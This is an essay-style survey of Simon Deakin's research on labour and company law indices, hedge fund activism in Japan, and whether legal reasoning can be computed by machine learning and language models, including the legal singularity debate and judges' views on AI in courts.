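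In *Economic Growth and Labour Rights*, McGaughey (2026) argues that the Act does too little. McGaughey is a law professor at King's College London and an associate of Deakin's centre, which published his paper. He uses the same index but looks at Britain's rank. On the qualifying period for unfair dismissal, Britain moves from third worst of the 38 OECD countries to joint eighth worst, and on consultation over redundancies it stays joint sixth worst. He concludes that its overall position "barely moves".

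This is compatible with the government paper, in which Britain also remains well below average. By McGaughey's own figures, the shorter qualifying period extends protection to another 21% of the workforce. But a country rises in the ranking only by overtaking others, and most OECD countries have an even shorter period. He also criticises the Act for not changing employment status, on which he ranks Britain joint last. Carter and colleagues also record no change in that area.

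They differ more over zero-hours contracts. Carter and colleagues give the Act full marks on four of their five indicators on the subject, which lifts Britain's average across them from 0.1 to 0.95. McGaughey objects that nobody can assess the new right to guaranteed hours yet, because ministers still have to define an adequate offer and have put off the regulations until 2027. His argument is stronger, since a score is premature while the law is unfinished. He is also sceptical about enforcement, because the Fair Work Agency will have 600 inspectors for 1.4 million employers.

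### Shareholder protection and legal origins

Deakin's team used the same technique on company law, to test a theory that Rafael La Porta and three other economists proposed in the late 1990s. The four economists had found that countries with common law, which comes from England, protected investors better than countries with civil law, which is based on codes, as in France. The common law countries also had larger stock markets. Supporters of the theory concluded that a country's "legal origin", which colonial rulers had often imposed, still influenced its economy through the quality of its law.

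La Porta and his colleagues had compared countries' laws at a single date, so their data could not show whether stock markets grew after investors gained more rights. Armour, Deakin and colleagues (2009), in *Shareholder Protection and Stock Market Development*, therefore built an index that tracks the law from year to year. It covers, for example, how easily shareholders can remove directors and whether someone who buys a controlling stake must offer to buy everyone else's shares. The team defined each indicator by what a rule does, so that a country would not score badly for reaching the same result through a different legal device.

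They then tested whether stock markets developed further in countries that had strengthened shareholders' rights. Their measures included the total value of listed shares, the value of trading and the number of listed companies. They controlled for legal origin, economic development and the rule of law.

Common law countries protected shareholders more than civil law countries between 1995 and 2005, as legal origin theory predicts, but civil law countries were catching up. Armour and colleagues found no evidence that stronger protection made stock markets grow in the long run. They suggest that some laws may have protected shareholders too much, that rules copied from abroad may not have worked as expected, or that legal origin matters less than many economists had supposed.

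The result is evidence against the idea that a government can enlarge its stock market just by importing Anglo-American company law. It is weaker evidence against a slow influence of legal origin, because eleven years is a short time for a legal system and the period included the dot-com boom and crash. In 2008, La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer answered their critics by restating the theory more broadly, describing legal origin as a lasting style of regulating economic life. A test of shareholder rights alone could hardly refute this broader theory.

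Later studies by Deakin's team gave mixed results. *An End to Consensus?*, by Deakin, Sarkar and Singh, found that shareholder protection helped stock markets grow in common law countries and in developing countries, but not in civil law countries. *Is There a Relationship Between Shareholder Protection and Stock Market Development?*, by Deakin, Sarkar and Siems (2017), used data on 28 countries. It found only weak evidence that shareholder protection raised the value of shares or the amount of trading, and some evidence that it reduced the number of listed companies. There was stronger evidence that growing stock markets led countries to change their laws. This fits Deakin's view that law and the economy coevolve. It is also a reason for caution about the labour law estimates, because employment may well influence labour law in the same way.

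### Hedge fund activism in Japan

Deakin also studied what happens when shareholders try to use their rights, which an index of written law cannot show. He did this work in Japan with John Buchanan, a researcher at the CBR, and Dominic Chai, a management scholar. Activist hedge funds buy a stake in a company and press its managers to change how they run it, often by paying out more cash to shareholders. Buchanan and colleagues trace the practice to the United States in the 1980s. Several American studies had found that it improved the performance of the target companies.

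*Hedge Fund Activism in Japan*, by Buchanan, Chai and Deakin, follows the public and often confrontational campaigns that hedge funds ran in Japan between 2001 and the 2008 financial crisis. Japan looked like a promising target because many of its companies held large cash reserves and its company law gave shareholders considerable powers. Mitsuhashi (2013), reviewing the book, notes that the legal environment had much in common with that of Britain and the United States. The funds had some early success but eventually failed.

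The book attributes this to a disagreement about what a company is. The funds assumed that managers should run it for the shareholders, while many Japanese managers saw it as a lasting community in which shareholders were only one group among several. A well-known case from 2007 shows how little formal rights could achieve against that view. The American fund Steel Partners bid for Bull-Dog Sauce, a condiment maker, whose managers proposed to dilute the fund's stake by issuing new share rights to everyone else and paying the fund in cash. More than 80% of the shareholders' votes supported the plan, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld it.

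At Bull-Dog, most shareholders sided with the managers. This fits poorly with agency theory, the standard view in economics that managers are the agents of shareholders, who need ways to control them. *Agency Theory in Practice* (Buchanan, Chai and Deakin, 2013) examined the theory against how Japanese managers and shareholders had reacted to the funds.

The three returned to the target companies in *Unexpected Corporate Outcomes from Hedge Fund Activism in Japan* (2018), using financial data from one year and three years after 2007. American experience suggested that the targets would improve. The researchers found no lasting change in how effective management was, in managers' decisions or in how the companies managed their workers, and stock market investors consistently viewed the targets unfavourably. Those years included the global financial crisis, so the comparison with American results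 from other periods is inexact.

The research shows that shareholder pressure did not change these companies, but it does not show whether they would have done better by giving way. Its findings are also specific to their time. Activist funds have since returned to Japan in greater numbers, after the authorities introduced a stewardship code for investors in 2014 and a corporate governance code for companies in 2015.

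## The turn to artificial intelligence and the limits of computing law

Deakin came to artificial intelligence through labour law. In *The Law-Technology Cycle and the Future of Work* (2018), he and Christopher Markou, a legal scholar then at the CBR, asked how labour law would cope with online platforms and machine learning. They argued that digital technologies grew out of earlier phases of industrialisation and do not mark a new stage of capitalism, and that law helps to bring about technological change as well as responding to it.

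They then asked whether computers could do the work of the law itself. They posted their main answer, *Ex Machina Lex*, in June 2019, and it became a chapter of *Is Law Computable?*, published in November 2020. In January 2020 Deakin began a research project with Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo. He said in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Joint research project on legal systems and AI selected for funding* (2020) that the project's central question was "is law computable?"

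### Classifying a courier

Markou and Deakin (2019), in *Ex Machina Lex*, accept that much legal reasoning resembles an algorithm, a procedure that turns inputs into a result by fixed steps. In an unfair dismissal claim, a tribunal asks whether the claimant was an employee, whether she had served the qualifying period, whether the employer had a permitted reason and whether it acted reasonably. A computer could easily follow the same order, but terms such as "employee" and "reasonably" are difficult. Markou and Deakin point out that machine learning can replicate legal reasoning only if someone translates the law's verbal categories into mathematical functions. Samuel (2023) quotes this passage in *Is Legal Knowledge Regressing (Thanks to AI)?*, a review article on the book.

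Their example is the classification of work relationships. To illustrate the translation with invented numbers, suppose a developer trains a program on several thousand past disputes and it arrives at these scores: +3 if the company controls how the person works, +2 if it sets her pay, −2 if she supplies her own equipment and −4 if the contract lets her send a substitute. Anyone with a total above zero counts as a worker. A courier with all four features scores −1 and has hardly any rights. Without the substitution clause, she would score +3 and could claim holiday pay.

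Markou and Deakin argue that this approach misses the reflexivity of legal knowledge, meaning that courts shape legal categories as they apply them. A program that looks for cats in photographs can be checked against what the photographs show, but there is no such independent check on a courier's status, because she is a worker if the courts decide that she is. Companies also react to the decisions. Once they learn that a substitution clause removes rights, they have a reason to put one in every contract, even where nobody will use it, and a court may then give such clauses less weight. The score of −4 would still describe the old cases correctly but would give wrong answers in new ones. The Supreme Court changed its emphasis between its Uber and Deliveroo rulings, relying heavily in the second on the riders' right to send a substitute.

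The other problem is that legal rules are incomplete when applied to new facts. If an app offers fewer jobs to couriers who often refuse them, none of the four scores covers this practice, and someone has to decide whether it amounts to control. A program trained only on employees and the self-employed could not have produced the intermediate category of "worker".

This is a strong argument against a fixed scoring program. It is weaker against one that developers retrain after every new judgment, since human judges also rely on earlier cases. But even the retrained program needs someone else to decide each new point first.

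Markou and Deakin direct the argument at the "legal singularity", Benjamin Alarie's term for a future legal system that data and AI have made functionally complete, with little legal uncertainty left. They call it a mirage because lawmakers would have to specify in advance how every rule applies, however much society changed. They still think pursuing it could do harm by diverting resources into fruitless projects and weakening the law's autonomy, which is its capacity to settle disputes by legal reasons rather than by whatever a computer system measures.

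In the book's introduction, *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, Deakin and Markou (2020) add an objection that would hold even if the technology worked. They point out that a judge exercises power, which is legitimate only if the procedure meets society's expectations. They cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that a rule's legal validity does not settle whether people should obey it, so official demands must always face moral scrutiny. Such scrutiny is hard when a program is too complex to understand or its owner keeps it as a trade secret.

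They also quote the American law professor Eugene Volokh, who takes nearly the opposite view. Volokh argues that if a program reliably writes opinions we find sound, we should accept it, however it produces them.

### The case for the legal singularity

Alarie, a Canadian law professor who also runs a legal technology business, first made his case in 2016. He expected that, throughout the century, people would record far more of what happens in the world as data and computers would get better at finding patterns in it. These trends would lead to a legal system "beyond the complete understanding of any person". He accepted that the sceptics were right for the time being, but predicted that the evidence would eventually prove them wrong.

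Alarie and Abdi Aidid developed the idea in a 2023 book, *The Legal Singularity*. Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, sets out their case in detail before attacking it. Much of their case concerns fairness. When the law is uncertain, people need expensive advice to find out where they stand, and the better-funded side can exploit the doubt. If anyone could get an immediate and reliable answer to a legal question, poorer people would gain most. Aidid and Alarie offer evidence that this is feasible. Their own models predict, with more than 90% accuracy, the outcome of cases on the "economic substance" doctrine, under which American courts disregard transactions that have no real purpose apart from saving tax.

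Deakin and Markou had described legal reasoning as a kind of experimentation. Aidid and Alarie reply that the experiment is on litigants, whose "life, liberty or property" is at stake. They add that computers would use the same established rules and facts as lawyers do. They also cite research on American federal courts as evidence that traditional reasoning produces predictable injustices, particularly for women and people of colour.

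The objection about litigants is serious. If a courier has to wait three years for the Supreme Court to clarify her status, knowing that the law is evolving does little to help her. Markou concedes that courts are slow, costly and unequal, but he expects the remedy to make matters worse. Someone would still have to choose the training data, decide which features count and set the thresholds, and the public has even less access to those decisions than to the courts. He also complains that Aidid and Alarie misread *Ex Machina Lex* as a claim that law has a mysterious essence, when its argument is about how legal categories develop.

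Markou concludes that the legal singularity should be rejected because "what it promises is no longer law". This is less persuasive than his point about who makes the choices. A tenant who can find out for free whether her eviction is lawful may not mind if legal theorists refuse to call the system that told her "law". Markou is also defending his own earlier work, and he thanks Deakin for comments on the draft.

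### The project with Hitotsubashi University

Deakin led the UK–Japan project with Mihoko Sumida, a law professor at Hitotsubashi, from 2020 to 2023. British and Japanese public research funders paid for it. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Legal Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, it had three parts:

- The first developed scenarios for the future use of AI in law, through "horizon scanning", a method from the 1960s in which researchers look for developments that do not follow existing trends.
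- The second asked whether statistics from past cases could represent the reasoning behind decisions on employment status, and whether the same techniques would work in accounting.
- The third, under the Cambridge lawyer Felix Steffek, tried to predict the outcomes of disputes and drew up ethical guidelines.

The second part came closest to testing *Ex Machina Lex*. It produced several theoretical publications and the poor law study, which looked at an eighteenth-century precursor of employment status. The project's publication list contains no statistical model of modern status decisions, so the courier example remains largely theoretical.

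For the work on prediction, the researchers compiled the Cambridge Law Corpus, a collection of more than 250,000 British court and tribunal decisions. Most date from this century, though a few go back to the sixteenth. Because the judgments name real people, the team restricts access to university researchers with ethical clearance. France has gone further, with a 2019 law that bans using judges' identities to evaluate, compare or predict how they decide.

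The project's most useful finding was that the usual way of testing such predictions is flawed. In most published studies, a program reads one part of a judgment, typically the statement of facts, and predicts the result announced in another part. But judges write their judgments knowing who has won. A judge who has decided that a dismissal was unfair will probably dwell on the employer's failure to give a warning and pass quickly over the employee's lateness. A program can learn to recognise this slant and score well without being able to forecast decisions. A proper test would use documents that existed before the decision, such as the claim form and the employer's response. The Cambridge corpus does not contain these, since it too consists of judgments.

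The same doubt applies to any high accuracy figure, including Aidid and Alarie's 90%, unless the facts came from a source other than the judgment. Their figure also covers only one tax doctrine, and up to one case in ten is still predicted wrongly. Those cases are likely to include many of the unusual ones, in which people most need advice.

The horizon-scanning workshop took place in Cambridge in March 2023, after the pandemic had delayed it by more than two years. Just over 30 lawyers, human resources managers, trade unionists and academics discussed AI at work, starting from summaries of about 100 recent news stories and opinion pieces. They split into three groups to consider performance assessments, freelance work and workplace disputes. They agreed that employers might rely too much on biased and error-prone systems to cut costs. They also expected more freelance work to strengthen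 employers unless the law gave freelancers new rights over surveillance and pay.

They thought automation could make justice easier to obtain in disputes, but could also leave workers without a representative and with less information than their employers. This was the informed opinion of a small group, some of whom had a stake in the outcome, and not a forecast.

### Explaining old cases and deciding new ones

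Deakin's theory of legal evolution gives statistical methods a more positive role. In *Evolutionary Interpretation*, Deakin and Markou (2022) compare legal change with backpropagation, the usual way of training a neural network. The computer works backwards from each error to find how much each weight contributed to it, then adjusts the weights accordingly. In law, appeals and repeated litigation correct errors. Deakin and Markou regard both legal change and backpropagation as forms of "direct fitting", in which a system comes to match its environment without anyone planning the result.

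They conclude that machine learning may help to explain how law has changed over the long run. Deciding the next case is a different task, because a judge has to extend earlier decisions to facts that nobody has considered before. They attribute this ability to the generative power of natural language, and think machine learning is unlikely to capture it well. Markou calls it "forward-propagation". (Computer scientists use that term for something else, the step in which a network turns an input into an output.)

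The comparison is loose. Backpropagation needs a correct answer as its target and calculates which way to move each weight, whereas evolution has no target or calculated direction. The article's earlier point about reflexivity makes the difference larger, since courts have no correct answers to check their decisions against. Still, the practical conclusion does not depend on the analogy. A historian can learn from a model that fits two centuries of cases, whether or not it could decide a new one. Masha Medvedeva of the University of Groningen was the article's designated replier.

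Deakin and Shuku later used the historian Lorraine Daston's terms "thin" and "thick" to describe the same limit. Thin rules are rigid and assume a stable world where people can foresee every possibility. Statistical algorithms resemble thin rules, while legal concepts are thick, with enough detail and flexibility to cope with change. In the poor law dictionary, for instance, "absent" counted as a restrictive word, though a judge would want to know why the servant was away and whether her master had agreed. Deakin and Shuku therefore want lawyers to check statistical results against the cases, and researchers to disclose the choices they make in building a model.

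The law also has thin rules, such as the two-year qualifying period for unfair dismissal, which a computer can apply well. A review of Daston's work, published on the legal website Jotwell, suggests that thick rules resemble the common law and thin rules resemble legal codes, but describes the comparison as inexact. The contrast between thick and thin rules also suits some programs better than others. A dictionary score is fully a thin rule, while a modern language model treats the same word differently in different sentences.

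### Language models and the authority to judge

*Evolutionary Interpretation* appeared in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. In it, Deakin and Markou claimed that machine learning lacked a judge's ability to generate natural language. That claim has aged badly, because large language models now generate it. A lawyer can give such a model the Uber and Deliveroo judgments, describe a new kind of app, and get a reasoned argument for either side.

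Yoan Hermstrüwer, who uses experiments and computational methods to study legal reasoning, reports that the leading models produce impressive legal work even without help. Their accuracy and reasoning improve substantially when they can retrieve relevant documents, according to *The Judicial Mind of Large Language Models*, HKU's notice of his talk. Markou, drawing on the computer scientist Reuben Binns, objects that a single new decision can overturn a common law rule at once, while one new example hardly changes a machine learning model trained on thousands of old ones. Retrieval weakens this objection, because a model that looks up the law before answering can read the new decision and apply it the same day, without retraining.

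Courts and lawyers have already changed how they work. In *What a difference a year makes* (2025), Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls is the judge in charge of civil justice in England and Wales, said that lawyers had gone within a year from denying the value of AI to "piling into" it. New Law Journal's *AI boom collides with courtroom reality* (2025) reports that Lord Justice Birss, an appeal judge, has admitted using ChatGPT in a ruling. It also describes court documents full of citations to cases that do not exist, and warns that courts will hold the heads of law firms responsible. These invented cases are evidence against relying on the models unchecked, but a clerk with a law database can catch them in minutes, and they do not show that the models cannot reason about real cases.

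Some judges expect machines to make decisions as well as assist with them. In a speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026), the speaker guessed that automated decisions would extend further than many people now imagine. The speaker gave the example of personal injury compensation, calling it "very much a mechanical or algorithmic exercise" once the machine has all the recent awards. Setting compensation for a broken wrist mostly involves comparing it with other broken wrists, so it requires less judgment about how people ought to behave than deciding whether the defendant was careless. The speaker did not expect lawyers or judges to disappear.

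According to Cambridge Judge Business School, Deakin's project found that language models such as GPT-4 can help to annotate cases, a slow part of building a large collection. This fits the division of labour in the 2022 article, in which machines help to study the law and people decide what it is. But that division now needs a defence that does not depend on what machines are unable to do.

The book's introduction contains the better defence, that judging is an exercise of power. Even if a language model reasoned as well as a good judge about whether an app's ratings amount to control, its answer would settle a disputed question about the rights of thousands of couriers. Somebody would still have to decide who may give such answers and how the losing side can challenge them. In *Speech by the President of the King's Bench Division* (2025), Dame Victoria Sharp, another senior English judge,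 warned that without proper regulation, opaque AI decisions could undermine the values that make law legitimate.

Yet legitimacy is also an argument for using AI, because people lose confidence in courts they cannot afford to use. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* gives access to justice as the main reason for lawyers and judges to adopt AI "wholeheartedly".

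Reviewers of *Is Law Computable?* were broadly sympathetic to its doubts. F. Tim Knight, a law librarian in Toronto, called it "an important collection of critical papers" in a review quoted on a bookseller's page. Samuel argues that some AI researchers have revived an old and discredited picture of law. Deakin and Markou trace that picture to Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher who hoped that people could settle disputes by calculation. Samuel traces it further back, through the long effort to reduce Roman law to a set of axioms. This criticism applies better to programs that deduce answers from fixed rules than to language models, which learn from the untidy texts that lawyers write. Still, a government that dislikes independent courts might value a judge it can reprogram, and Samuel thinks that robot judges may come, especially if liberal democracies slide into authoritarianism.

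On Deakin's theory, law needs a steady supply of new disputes to adapt. Letting a program decide routine claims, with a right of appeal to a human judge, could reduce that supply. This compromise would be quicker and cheaper than the present system, and a person would still make the final decision if the loser appealed. But if most people accepted the program's answer, judges would see fewer new disputes, and outdated rules could survive for longer.
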